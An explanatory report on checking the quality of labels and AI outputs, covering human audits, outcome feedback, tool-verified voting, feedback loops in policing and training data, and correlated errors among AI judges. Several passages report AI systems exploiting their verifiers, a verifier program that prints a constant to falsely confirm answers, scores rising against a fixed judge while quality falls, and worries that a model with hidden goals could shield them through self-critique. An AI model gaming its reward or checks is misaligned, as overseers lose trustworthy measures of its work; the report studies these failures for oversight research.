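This is an argument, not an experimental result, and how strongly it applies depends on the task. If reviewers can recognise almost every kind of mistake, few will remain. Later evidence can also expose what reviewers missed, as when experiments led physicists to give up the idea that light travels through an "aether". The danger is greatest when people can't judge the work reliably and a mistake could do serious harm before such evidence arrives.

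### Rules for using human inspectors

For the company with the message sorter, this suggests four working rules.

- Have employees label messages before they see the sorter's answer.
- Use several inspectors who can't see each other's answers. If they have all seen the same suggestion, their agreement means much less.
- Plant known errors among the messages. It is often easiest to alter a correct item, as Huang and colleagues did, because the company then only has to confirm that the change made it wrong. It should remove these items before training.
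- Measure how many planted errors each inspector catches, and how often they reject labels known to be right.

The last two rules also allow the company to correct its estimate of the error rate:

true error rate = (share of labels rejected − f) / (c − f)

where c is the share of wrong labels that the inspector catches and f is the share of correct labels that the inspector wrongly rejects. If an employee catches 60 percent of planted errors, wrongly rejects 2 percent of correct labels and rejects 7.8 percent of the audit sample, the estimated error rate is 5.8 / 58 = 10 percent. With only 50 planted errors, the catch rate has a margin of about 14 points either way, so the true error rate could easily be anywhere from 8 to 13 percent.

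The planted errors also have to resemble the real ones. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people caught 82 percent of swapped digits but only 31 percent of errors that involved the reporting rules, so a test that planted only swapped digits would have missed this weakness. The company should therefore measure the catch rate for each kind of error separately and repeat the test as the sorter changes, although it can't plant a kind of error that nobody has thought of.

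## Feedback from the world and from mechanical tests

Outcomes can reveal a kind of error that nobody has thought of. Suppose every employee agrees with the company's three classifiers that the 300 "Great job with my delivery" messages are not complaints. If the courier's log shows that 280 of the parcels arrived late, the labels are probably wrong. The log doesn't depend on how anyone reads the messages, so it can reveal a misreading that the employees and classifiers all share.

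But the log only records when the parcels arrived, so it can't show what the customers meant. A few may have been sincere and not minded the delay. Other outcomes have similar gaps.

| Outcome | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A program passes its tests | It gives the expected results on the tested inputs | Other inputs, and whether the tests describe what people wanted |
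| A second calculation gives the same number | The arithmetic is right | Whether this was the right quantity to calculate |
| A proof checker accepts a proof | The conclusion follows from the stated assumptions | Whether the formal statement matches the original question |
| An experiment confirms a prediction | The prediction held for these samples | Other conditions, and errors of measurement |
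| A log contains an event | Someone or something recorded it | Events that nobody recorded, and what the event means |

Suppose a model writes a program that counts late deliveries, and the tests check that a parcel due on Monday and delivered on Tuesday counts as late. The program can pass every test and still wrongly count parcels that customers had asked to postpone. If the person who wrote the tests also forgot about postponements, running the program will not reveal the mistake. Yang and colleagues point out that rewards based on outcomes may still depend on rules, reference answers and environments that people created.

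### Letting programs reweight the vote

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) reports that in majority-vote training, the majority answer is wrong much more often on harder questions. *TRUER* (2026) found that in the last part of one such training run, 82 percent of the reward errors were rewards for wrong answers, and the rest were missing rewards for right ones.

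*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that training did the most damage on moderately difficult problems, where a model can produce plausible wrong answers that attract a majority. When the problems were far too hard for the model, a false consensus rarely formed, and the model had few correct answers to lose. This pattern doesn't always hold, since Wang and colleagues' small model converged almost completely on wrong answers to very hard problems.

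Liao and colleagues' method uses a code interpreter, a tool that runs programs, to check the answers before the vote.

1. The model in training writes 64 answers to a problem.
2. For each answer, a second language model, the verifier, reads the problem and the reasoning and writes a short program to compute the result. Its instructions tell it not to assume that the reasoning is correct.
3. The interpreter runs the program.
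4. If the output matches the answer, that answer gets ω votes instead of one.
5. The answer with the most votes becomes the pseudo-label.

Suppose 30 of the 64 answers are "18" (wrong), 12 are "24" (right), and the rest are scattered. With ω = 5, if the programs confirm ten of the "24" answers and three of the "18" answers, "24" gets 2 + 10 × 5 = 52 votes and "18" gets 27 + 3 × 5 = 42. The correct answer wins although it was far behind in the plain vote. If the programs confirm only six of the "24" answers, "24" gets 36 votes and loses.

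The table shows accuracy after training with plain votes and then with weighted votes.

| Model | AIME 2024 (hardest) | AMC | MATH-500 (easiest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.8 → 20.8 | 48.9 → 50.9 | 73.0 → 74.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 3.5 → 4.1 | 28.6 → 30.7 | 63.2 → 65.0 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 36.4 → 40.0 | 71.7 → 74.2 | 88.4 → 89.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 7.5 → 8.3 | 16.9 → 19.9 | 40.0 → 42.2 |
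| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 13.3 → 17.1 | 31.3 → 34.2 | 61.6 → 63.3 |

All 15 comparisons favour the weighted vote, which is good evidence that it helps. The individual gains are less certain, because many are no larger than the usual variation between runs. The paper's headline relative improvement of 31.6 percent on AIME 2024 is a gain of 5 points, or one and a half problems out of 30. On MATH-500, weighting added 0.2 points on each of the two easiest levels and 2.0 to 2.3 points on each of the three hardest.

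About half of the improvement on AIME 2024 came from having a language model check the answers without running code. Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B scored 15.8 percent with plain votes, 18.3 when a verifier of the same size judged the answers without running anything, and 20.8 when the verifier could also run its programs. The method worked best when verified answers had a moderate weight. Giving them five votes each worked better than giving them ten or counting only verified answers, probably because the verifier makes mistakes too.

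The method lowered accuracy when the verifier was very weak. When both the model and the verifier had only 0.5 billion parameters, accuracy on MATH-500 was 32.0 percent with weighted votes and 34.6 percent with plain ones. Some of the verifier's programs didn't run, and others simply printed the answer they were supposed to check. One consisted of several lines of comments followed by `print(1)`. It calculated nothing, but it ran and its output matched the answer, so the answer gained extra votes without being checked, just as when an employee accepts the label on the screen.

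Even a good verifier can misread the problem in the same way as the model, and its program will then confirm the wrong answer. Ma and Zhang (2026) note in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* that a successful run shows only that the program ran, not that it solves the original problem.

Ma and Zhang also measured a second limit, which is that a weighted vote can only choose among answers the model has already given. They took 16 answers from each of three models to each of 150 competition problems. The majority was wrong about 22 percent of the time, and the right answer appeared among the 16 in only 43 percent of those cases. No reweighting could have corrected the rest.

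Programs that solve the problem from scratch can produce new answers. Ma and Zhang had each model write eight programs per problem and replaced the majority answer if enough of the programs agreed on a different one. Requiring five to agree corrected 2.8 wrong answers per 100 cases and spoiled 0.7 correct ones, while requiring six corrected 2.6 and spoiled none. The programs therefore fixed only about one wrong majority in eight, but eight more rounds of ordinary reasoning by the same model hardly ever changed the answer. Ma and Zhang don't claim that running the code made the difference, since writing a program may also lead a model to approach the problem differently.

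### Patrols that find crime where they are sent

A code interpreter's output doesn't depend on which answer the model ranks highest. Many records of real events are less independent of the system, because its decisions determine where people look for those events.

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. The patrols then find crimes in those places, and the police add them to the records. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues analysed this process in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) using an urn model, a standard tool in probability theory.

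The urn contains balls of two colours, one for each of two neighbourhoods, A and B. Each day the police draw a ball, put it back, and send their only officer to the matching neighbourhood. If the officer finds a crime there, the police add another ball of that colour. The share of B balls is both the system's estimate of B's share of the crime and the probability that the officer patrols B.

Suppose first that both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate. The share of B balls then settles at a value that depends on the starting balls and on early luck. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run share from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. The officer never records a false crime, but the system doesn't learn that the crime rates are equal.

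Now suppose that an officer finds a crime on 10 percent of visits to A and 11 percent of visits to B. B has 52.4 percent of the crime, so it should get 52.4 percent of the patrols. But new balls arrive in the ratio

new B balls : new A balls = (11 × B balls in the urn) : (10 × A balls in the urn)

The ratio of B balls to other balls is 10 percent higher among the new balls than in the urn, whatever the urn contains. B's share therefore keeps rising, and Ensign and colleagues prove that it converges to 100 percent.

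With such similar crime rates, this takes a very long time. If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour and we ignore chance, it takes about 30,000 recorded crimes for B to have twice as many balls as A. The drift is faster when the rates differ more or when the system forgets old records, as real software does.

Crimes that residents report, by contrast, enter the records no matter where the officer is. Ensign and colleagues give a formula for the long-run result when the system uses both kinds of record. The last column below shows that result with both kinds weighted equally. The Oakland rows use estimates of drug use in neighbourhoods of Oakland, California.

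| Comparison | Share of crime in the first area | Long-run share of patrols, officers' finds only | Long-run share of patrols, finds and public reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% and 10% crime rates | 52.4% | 100% | 53.6% |
| Oakland's two areas with the most recorded crime | 56.7% | 100% | 59.9% |
| Oakland's top area and a randomly chosen one | 61.0% | 100% | 65.9% |

Public reports remove most of the error but not all of it. This is an optimistic case, because the formula assumes that residents everywhere report crime in proportion to how much there is, when reporting actually varies between areas and types of crime. Oakland's police records also gave the system a poor starting point. The top area had 87 times as many recorded incidents as the randomly chosen one (609 versus 7), although its estimated drug use was only 1.6 times higher.

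The researchers also ran one-year simulations with PredPol, a commercial policing program. Its predictions varied widely between runs and didn't settle at the right shares. Public reports did not reliably prevent this.

Ensign and colleagues propose that the system discard some of the crimes that officers find. If 90 percent of patrols go to A, the system ignores 90 percent of the crimes found in A and 10 percent of those found in B. Suppose officers make 100 visits, 90 to A and 10 to B, and find a crime on one visit in ten in each area. They find nine crimes in A and one in B, and the correction leaves an average of 0.9 crimes in each. This serves the same purpose as the weights in the company's mixed audit sample. In the simulations, the corrected system's estimates centred on the true shares, though PredPol's were still noisy. The correction relies on officers finding crime at the true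 rate wherever they go. If they search more thoroughly in one area, the records will be biased even after the correction.

Ensign and colleagues point out that the same problem can affect other systems whose decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees. An employer learns how well someone works only after hiring them, and a court learns whether a prisoner reoffends only after releasing them. Suppose employees phone every customer whose message the sorter marks as a complaint. These calls will expose thank-you notes with the wrong label, but nobody phones the sarcastic customers, because the sorter has marked their messages as not complaints. The sorter could be right about every customer who gets a call and still miss all 300 sarcastic complaints. Calling a small random sample of the other customers would give the company outcomes for both labels.

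### When a model's outputs enter later training data

A system can also influence its future data by supplying some of the labels. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of photographs on the web. Some people tag their photographs by hand, while others accept a model's tags. The next model trains on both, with nothing to show which tags came from a model.

A more accurate classifier can distort the proportions in a dataset more than a less accurate one. Suppose a dataset has photographs of 200 nurses and 100 doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes the two. A classifier that always gives the most probable label will call everyone a nurse and be right two thirds of the time. If it labels another 300 similar photographs, the share labelled "nurse" in the combined data rises from 67 to 83 percent. A classifier that instead assigns "nurse" at random to two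 thirds of the new photographs is right only 56 percent of the time, but it keeps the share at 67 percent.

Taori and Hashimoto call a training method consistently calibrated if the proportions in a model's outputs stay close to those in its training data. (This is different from having accurate confidence scores.) Let δ be the largest average gap between the two. If each round adds m new human-labelled items and k model-labelled ones, the model's total drift from the original human proportions is never more than

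(m + k) / m × δ

When the model supplies 80 percent of new labels, its drift is limited to 5δ. Suppose the data have drifted by b. The next model drifts by up to b + δ, but the 20 percent of new labels that come from people have no drift. The drift in the data stops growing when b = 0.8 × (b + δ), which gives b = 4δ for the data and 5δ for the model. If people stop adding labels, there is no limit.

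The theorem also assumes that δ doesn't grow as the data grow, and that the new human labels keep the original proportions. If people begin to copy the model's tags, their labels no longer bring the data back toward those proportions.

Three experiments show how much δ matters.

- In the first, half of the images showed dogs, and δ was small. After 90 rounds with 80 percent of new labels from the model, the share of images that the model labelled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 points. Accuracy had improved by 1.6 points because there were more data.
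- The second used photographs of activities such as cooking, in which about 70 percent of the people were labelled female. The first model already predicted "female" for 90 percent, so δ was about 20 points and the limit of 5δ was useless. After 16 rounds the model predicted "female" for 97 percent. Even with half of the new labels from people, the figure was 95 percent.
- In the third, a small language model completed sentences. When it searched for the most probable completion, the average number of quotation marks, a sign of repetitive text, rose from 2.5 to 5.7 in 13 rounds, which was more than the estimated limit allowed. When it sampled completions at random from its more probable options, the number rose only from 0.4 to 0.6.

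Deliberately overfitting the language model to its training data made the search method much more stable, with 0.8 quotation marks after 13 rounds. But it also made the model far worse at predicting new text, so this is more a test of the theory than a practical remedy.

Calibration keeps proportions stable, but it doesn't make the labels correct. If human annotators mislabeled a third of female doctors as nurses in the original data, a perfectly calibrated model will preserve that error. A majority-vote pseudo-label also isn't calibrated, because it replaces a 60 to 40 split with a single answer.

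### Machine translation on Wikipedia

Translation systems learn from text on the web, including text that earlier translation systems produced. Taori and Hashimoto mention that researchers at Google worried about this and began to put hidden marks in their system's translations so that the researchers could recognise those translations later.

The risk is greater for languages with little text online outside Wikipedia. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025) reports that volunteers on four African-language editions of Wikipedia estimated that 40 to 60 percent of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. In the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, the magazine estimated that more than two thirds of the pages longer than several sentences contained some machine-translated text. A system that trains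 on these pages can learn an earlier system's mistakes as if they were normal usage.

These figures measure how much machine-made text is available to learn from, not how much worse later translation systems have become. To measure the decline in quality, researchers would need to train systems with and without these pages and compare their output with translations by fluent speakers.

Kenneth Wehr, who took over the Greenlandic edition of Wikipedia, began by deleting almost everything in it because he thought the edition could not survive otherwise. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding 'Hallucinations' to Wikipedia Articles* reports that editors elsewhere introduced new policies and restricted a number of people who were paid to translate articles with AI. Some of those translations had swapped sources, added unsourced sentences, or included paragraphs based on unrelated material.

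An editor can find a swapped source by opening the cited page, even without fluency in the language. Unnatural grammar is harder to catch because only a fluent reader will notice it, and a small language may have few fluent editors. Deleting a page also doesn't remove it from training data already copied.

### Late, rare and unmeasured outcomes

Even outcomes that a system doesn't influence may arrive too late. Suppose dissatisfied customers typically leave after two months and the company retrains its sorter every week. By the time a departure shows that a label was wrong, the sorter has trained on that label about eight times and used it to label other messages. Correcting that one label may then have little effect. To remove the later labels too, the company would need to have kept records of which version produced each label. A program's tests, by contrast, run in seconds, which is a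 large part of their appeal for training.

Outcomes also take longer to reveal errors when they are rare. Suppose the sorter misses an injury report in one message out of 1,000, and one in 50 of the missed reports leads to a lawsuit. The company would then face an average of one lawsuit per 50,000 messages, so it would have to process about 150,000 messages for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. Checking about 3,000 random messages would give the same chance of finding a missed report directly. Waiting for outcomes is therefore a poor way to find errors whose consequences are serious but uncommon, and by the time such an outcome occurs, someone has already been harmed.

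Some qualities don't show up in any outcome a machine can record. Yang and colleagues cite creative writing and open-ended questions as tasks with several good answers, where quality may depend on context, people's preferences or long-term effects. A company can measure something else instead, but training will then favour whatever improves that measurement. Suppose the company uses a model to answer complaints and rewards replies after which fewer customers ask for a refund. A reply that solves the problem would earn the reward, but so would one that makes the refund form hard to find. The refund records would look equally good in both cases, although anyone who read the replies could tell them apart.

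## Another AI system as auditor

The main attraction of AI auditors is that a second language model can read every reply a company's model sends, while people may have time to check only a sample. Checking an answer is also often easier than producing one, so a model may catch mistakes that it could have made itself.

AI checks can also take little compute. *Variation in Verification* (2025) compared using GPT-4o to write solutions to 181 fairly hard mathematics problems with using it to judge solutions that a much smaller model had written. The success rate was the same, but GPT-4o used 483 tokens per prompt when writing and only 193 when judging.

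*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that a low-cost verifier must also be accurate, and must stay accurate when another model is trained to win its approval. It argues that AI judges and human raters both fail under enough training pressure. An auditor also adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the system it checks.

### When checking is easier than producing

In the number puzzle Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 7 and 25 make 54 as (25 − 7) × 3. Finding that solution can mean searching through 192 ways to order the numbers, choose the operations and place the brackets, and with four numbers there are 7,680 ways (some of them equivalent). Checking the solution takes only two simple calculations. Researchers call this difference in difficulty between finding and checking a solution the generation-verification gap.

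Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish this kind of gap from two others. With facts, an answer can be easier to recognise than to recall. With style, a reader can tell good prose from bad without being able to write well, although it is hard to measure whether the reader is right.

When eight open models were trained on 150 invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, they consistently learned to confirm a fact before they could state it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the models quickly lost the ability to state the old ones but remained much better at confirming them.

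Larger models showed a similar pattern with real stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. They could neither state nor confirm the facts that people had written least about. They could confirm but not state facts with more coverage, and they could do both for facts with the most. Having a model check its own facts is therefore most useful for those with a moderate amount of coverage.

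*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) gives the usual argument that reasoning is easier to check than to write, because a writer has to discover a whole chain of steps, while a checker only has to follow it. But following a difficult proof can be hard too. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), experts spent over 500 hours labeling 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to recent competition problems. Three of the strongest models of the time had written the solutions, and 42 percent of the steps were wrong, counting those that relied on an earlier mistake.

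Of the 29 AI verifiers then tested on these steps, the weaker ones marked almost every step correct. The published scores imply that Llama-3.3-70B accepted about 98 percent of the correct steps but caught only about 10 percent of the wrong ones. GPT-5 did much better, with at least 79 percent on both measures.

A model can be better at judging solutions than at writing them, even on problems this hard. Only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were entirely correct, but when it judged whole solutions, its accuracy averaged over right and wrong ones was 78 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Newer models would probably verify solutions better, but they also write solutions that are harder to check.

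### A model that checks its own answers

He et al. used Countdown to test whether a model can train on its own verdicts. They gave 4,000 puzzles to two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, which had learned to predict text but had not been trained to follow instructions. Each model wrote a solution and then, in response to a second prompt, judged whether that solution was correct. Its yes-or-no answer was the reward.

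Both models became more accurate than they did when rewarded for confidence. Around step 200, fewer of the verdicts matched the truth because the model had begun to exploit the verifier. The share of verdicts that matched then recovered and stayed above 50 percent. The share of correct solutions kept rising, without the collapse that He and colleagues had seen with majority votes and confidence rewards.

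The check worked better in a version of the smaller model trained to follow instructions. Its accuracy started above 60 percent, already higher than the base model's final accuracy, and rose above 80 percent. This version improved with either of two wordings of the checking prompt, while the base model improved with only one.

These results are encouraging, but with a match of just over 50 percent, many verdicts could be wrong. Countdown also doesn't need an AI verifier, since a short program can check every solution perfectly. He and colleagues classify self-verification as an external reward, partly because a procedure that checks arithmetic stays equally reliable as the model changes. That is true of a program, but here the model does the arithmetic, so a flaw in its arithmetic can affect both its solutions and its verdicts.

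A model can usefully check its own work when checking takes a different and easier skill from the one that failed. A model that can't come up with (25 − 7) × 3 as a way to make 54 may still be able to multiply 18 by 3. But to check whether "complaint" is the right label for a thank-you note, the message sorter has to decide again whether the note is a complaint, which is the same judgment it just got wrong.

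Self-checks can also fail when a model has learned two conflicting answers. After teaching their models the invented facts, Davidson and colleagues changed some answers and trained the models on the new versions. The models stopped giving the old answers, but when asked to check answers, they confirmed both old and new as correct. The new training data contained no statement that the old answers were wrong, and real updates often lack one too.

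### How often different models make the same mistakes

If a model has the same blind spots when it checks its labels as when it wrote them, the obvious remedy is to have a different model check them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models' errors differ by counting how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both had answered incorrectly.

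| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

The chance figures assume that models are equally likely to pick any wrong option. Some wrong options are more tempting, so even models that had learned separately would agree more often than the chance figures. But that can hardly explain the most extreme cases. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions both got wrong.

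Models made more similar mistakes when they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the amounts by which their ratings differed from human ratings were also strongly correlated.

Shared mistakes distort AI judges' scores. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Scores were too high for models less accurate than the judge, because the key counted shared mistakes as correct, and too low for more accurate models, which lost marks wherever they were right and the judge was wrong.

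Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar bias when judges marked written answers without a key. They measured how similar two models are with

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would reach. Independent models score 0, and the maximum is 1. Agreement here includes how much probability each model gives to each option, and two different wrong answers count as a disagreement.

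Nine AI judges marked the answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions. The more similar a model was to the judge, the higher its marks, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, since accurate models tend to resemble good judges. After adjustment for accuracy, it was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, however, the Llama model got 51 percent right and the smaller Qwen model 41 percent.

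Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers. The more capable models made more similar mistakes. Better auditors may therefore make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them with the systems they audit.

### How much a second model adds

Suppose two models check the same claims, and each accepts a false claim 20 percent of the time. How often do both accept the same false claim? Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call this false agreement. If p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates on false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors, its rate is

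p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) × p₂ × (1 − p₂))

The table applies the formula to two equally accurate models.

| Each model accepts a false claim | Correlation of errors | Both accept it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 4.0% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 15% | 0.36 | 6.8% |

The researchers measured the two nonzero correlations themselves by testing 15 open models on five sets of claims, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, the average correlation was 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. But pairing models from different families lowered false agreement only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with another type of classifier it raised false agreement from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. A company choosing a second model should therefore care more about its accuracy than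 about who made it.

When the researchers used the models' written verdicts instead, up to 37 percent of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Some of these errors can be detected without true labels. The researchers paired each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" with "61 is more than 72". If two models both accept both claims, they must have made the same mistake. Besides the models' agreement, this check uses the fact that exactly one claim in each pair is true. It still misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are then consistent.

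Larger panels don't help as much as one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would carry the same information:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

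Adding more judges with this correlation can never raise the effective number of independent judges above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. On the main set of 1,000 items, the panel's majority was right 72.0 percent of the time and the best single judge 71.8 percent. On two other sets, the best judge beat the panel. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, but on 51 items all nine were wrong.

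The true label in this study was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. That explanation works less well for mathematics. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 17 of 330 math problems (5.2 percent), though a few of these could be mistakes in the answer key. Any system that picks one of the models' answers, by voting or otherwise, must also fail on those problems. Chen shows that this share can't be determined from the correlations between pairs of models. Even a detailed statistical model fitted to all the pairs predicted only 2.3 percent.

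A model can still learn from a second model's labels. Goel and colleagues trained large models on labels from smaller ones that had already learned the task. Before this training, the large models averaged 75.1 percent accuracy and their small teachers averaged 79.2 percent. Afterwards the large models averaged 82.5 percent, higher than their teachers, though training on true labels would have given 86.3 percent. The gains were greatest where the two models' initial mistakes differed most. This was partly because the accuracy gap was also larger in those cases, but a weaker relationship remained after the researchers adjusted for the gap.

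When a company uses an AI judge to estimate a model's accuracy, it can correct the judge's bias with some human labels. But a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues, which Kohli cites, shows that no such correction can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates.

### Training on a model's feedback

By the end of 2022, Anthropic, DeepMind and Google Brain were working on ways to train language models on feedback generated by models. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for example, a model criticises and rewrites its own responses, then trains on the revised versions.

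Critics argued in 2023 that this could amplify flaws in the original model's values and abilities. In the worst case, a model with hidden goals could use its criticisms to protect them. They preferred methods in which a model points out possible flaws and a person makes the final judgement, but conceded that experiments so far had found more benefit than harm. In Constitutional AI, the rewritten responses were generally less harmful than the originals, although many of the criticisms were inaccurate or overstated. Writing a criticism before rewriting helped small models but made no noticeable difference for large ones.

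Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, provide newer evidence in favour of model-made feedback. They trained four models to judge which of two answers is better, using no human labels. Each verdict counts as +1 or −1, depending on the preferred answer, and the pseudo-label is the sign of

average of the model's eight current verdicts + average of the item's earlier pseudo-labels

If the sum is zero, the item drops out of that round. The method also gives a small bonus to explanations that resemble the model's other explanations for the same item. Average accuracy on five tests rose from 68.6 to 71.0 percent for Qwen3-4B and from 70.9 to 73.5 for Qwen3-8B. These two models reached 69.8 and 72.5 percent when they trained on human labels.

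Averaging over earlier rounds keeps the labels stable, but it can also entrench mistakes. If an item's earlier labels were all wrong, eight correct verdicts can at best cancel them out, so the label won't become correct in that round. Training lasted only four passes through the data, so the study doesn't show what happens in a longer run.

The critics' concern seems most justified when models are trained longer or harder against a judge. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* cites earlier experiments in which models were trained against a fixed AI judge. The judge's scores kept rising, but the true quality of the answers peaked and then fell.

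Adding even a few true labels may prevent this. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, Shen, Tu and Wang (2026) had a larger model judge a small model's reasoning. The judge answers only "yes" or "no", and the reward is the probability it gives to "yes" relative to "no", unless that probability falls below a threshold. This takes a single step of computation, so the judge can score every response during training.

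In one set of experiments, researchers trained two small models on school-level word problems, using rewards from either the AI judge or a separate model that had learned to score solutions. Without true answers, three of the four runs collapsed. When the researchers also rewarded correct answers on about 3,000 labelled problems, no runs collapsed with either source of rewards.

In another experiment, Qwen3-0.6B trained on competition problems with a judge about 15 times its size. True answers existed for 919 older problems but not for about 14,000 others. The table shows average accuracy on three later competitions.

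| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2 | 16.5 | 11.5 |
| True answers only | 10.7 | 15.1 | 11.0 |
| Judge only | 15.5 | 18.3 | 13.0 |
| Judge and true answers | 16.7 | 20.7 | 15.2 |

The combination worked best, even though the true answers had only a tenth of the weight. The extra problems account for only part of the judge's advantage over true answers. When the judge scored just the 919 older problems, the model still did slightly better on all three competitions than it did with the true answers to those problems. This may be because a probability carries more information than a verdict of right or wrong.

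This is good evidence for combining a judge with true labels, but weaker evidence that models can correct themselves. The judge was much larger than the student and had information that the student lacked. The experiments also measured only mathematical accuracy, so they don't address the critics' concern about hidden goals.

### Filtering work for expert reviewers

People can keep the final judgement and still save time if models first remove work that is clearly wrong. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studies this for mathematical research, where AI systems can write many more proofs than experts can read, and most of the proofs are wrong. Correct proofs are rare and valuable, so the filter may reject only a small share of them, such as 5 percent. Within that limit, it should reject as many wrong proofs as possible.

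The number of proofs that experts have to read for each correct one they find is

1 + (1 − p) × (1 − r) / (p × (1 − f))

where p is the share of proofs that are correct, r is the share of wrong proofs that the filter rejects, and f is the share of correct proofs that it rejects. If 2 percent of proofs are correct, experts without a filter read 50 for each correct one.

Finding an error in a long proof is hard, but deciding whether a particular objection is valid is easier. Nie and colleagues' system, OSVerify, relies on this difference and treats the two as separate tasks.

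1. A proposer splits the proof into smaller and smaller parts and looks for possible errors in the whole proof and in each part.
2. A validator examines each proposed error several times, with the full proof in view, and decides whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof.
3. The system rejects the proof if the validator is sufficiently confident in at least one error. Otherwise the proof goes to an expert.

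The same model was much better at judging specific objections than whole proofs. On a set of research-level proofs, its score for ranking bad cases above good ones was 0.68 when it judged whole proofs and 0.90 when it judged specific objections, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Asking it to judge the whole proof more times brought little improvement after a certain point.

The table applies the formula to the measured rejection rates for one model, assuming that 2 percent of proofs are correct and the filter rejects 5 percent of those.

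| Filter | Proofs read per correct one, competition level | Proofs read per correct one, research level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 |
| Votes on whole proofs | 33 | 34 |
| OSVerify | 16 | 23 |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 6 | 20 |

The gains may be smaller in practice, because the researchers chose each confidence threshold using the correct proofs in the test set. A real user would have to set it on other proofs and hope that the new ones were similar. To train the validator, the researchers also needed labels for which objections were serious. An untrained copy supplied many of these after seeing a reference answer, and this outside information made its judgements useful as labels.

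Nie and colleagues also ran the system, with stronger models, on 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI. It found errors in all of them. OpenAI's internal models had overlooked these errors, and human experts confirmed them. The main results still held after corrections. The system also served as the verifier for an AI problem solver that proved three open conjectures, and experts then confirmed the proofs.

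This arrangement handles shared errors better than sending people only the cases on which models disagree, because then no one reviews the mistakes the models share. Here, if the proposer and validator both miss a flaw, the proof still goes to an expert. The expert spends time reading a flawed proof, but the shared mistake doesn't by itself let a false result through.

OSVerify's mistakes can go unnoticed among the proofs it rejects. If the validator wrongly treats an unusual but valid technique as an error, experts will never see the proofs that use it, and the system will appear to be saving them time. Experts can look for such mistakes by reading a small random sample of the rejected proofs.
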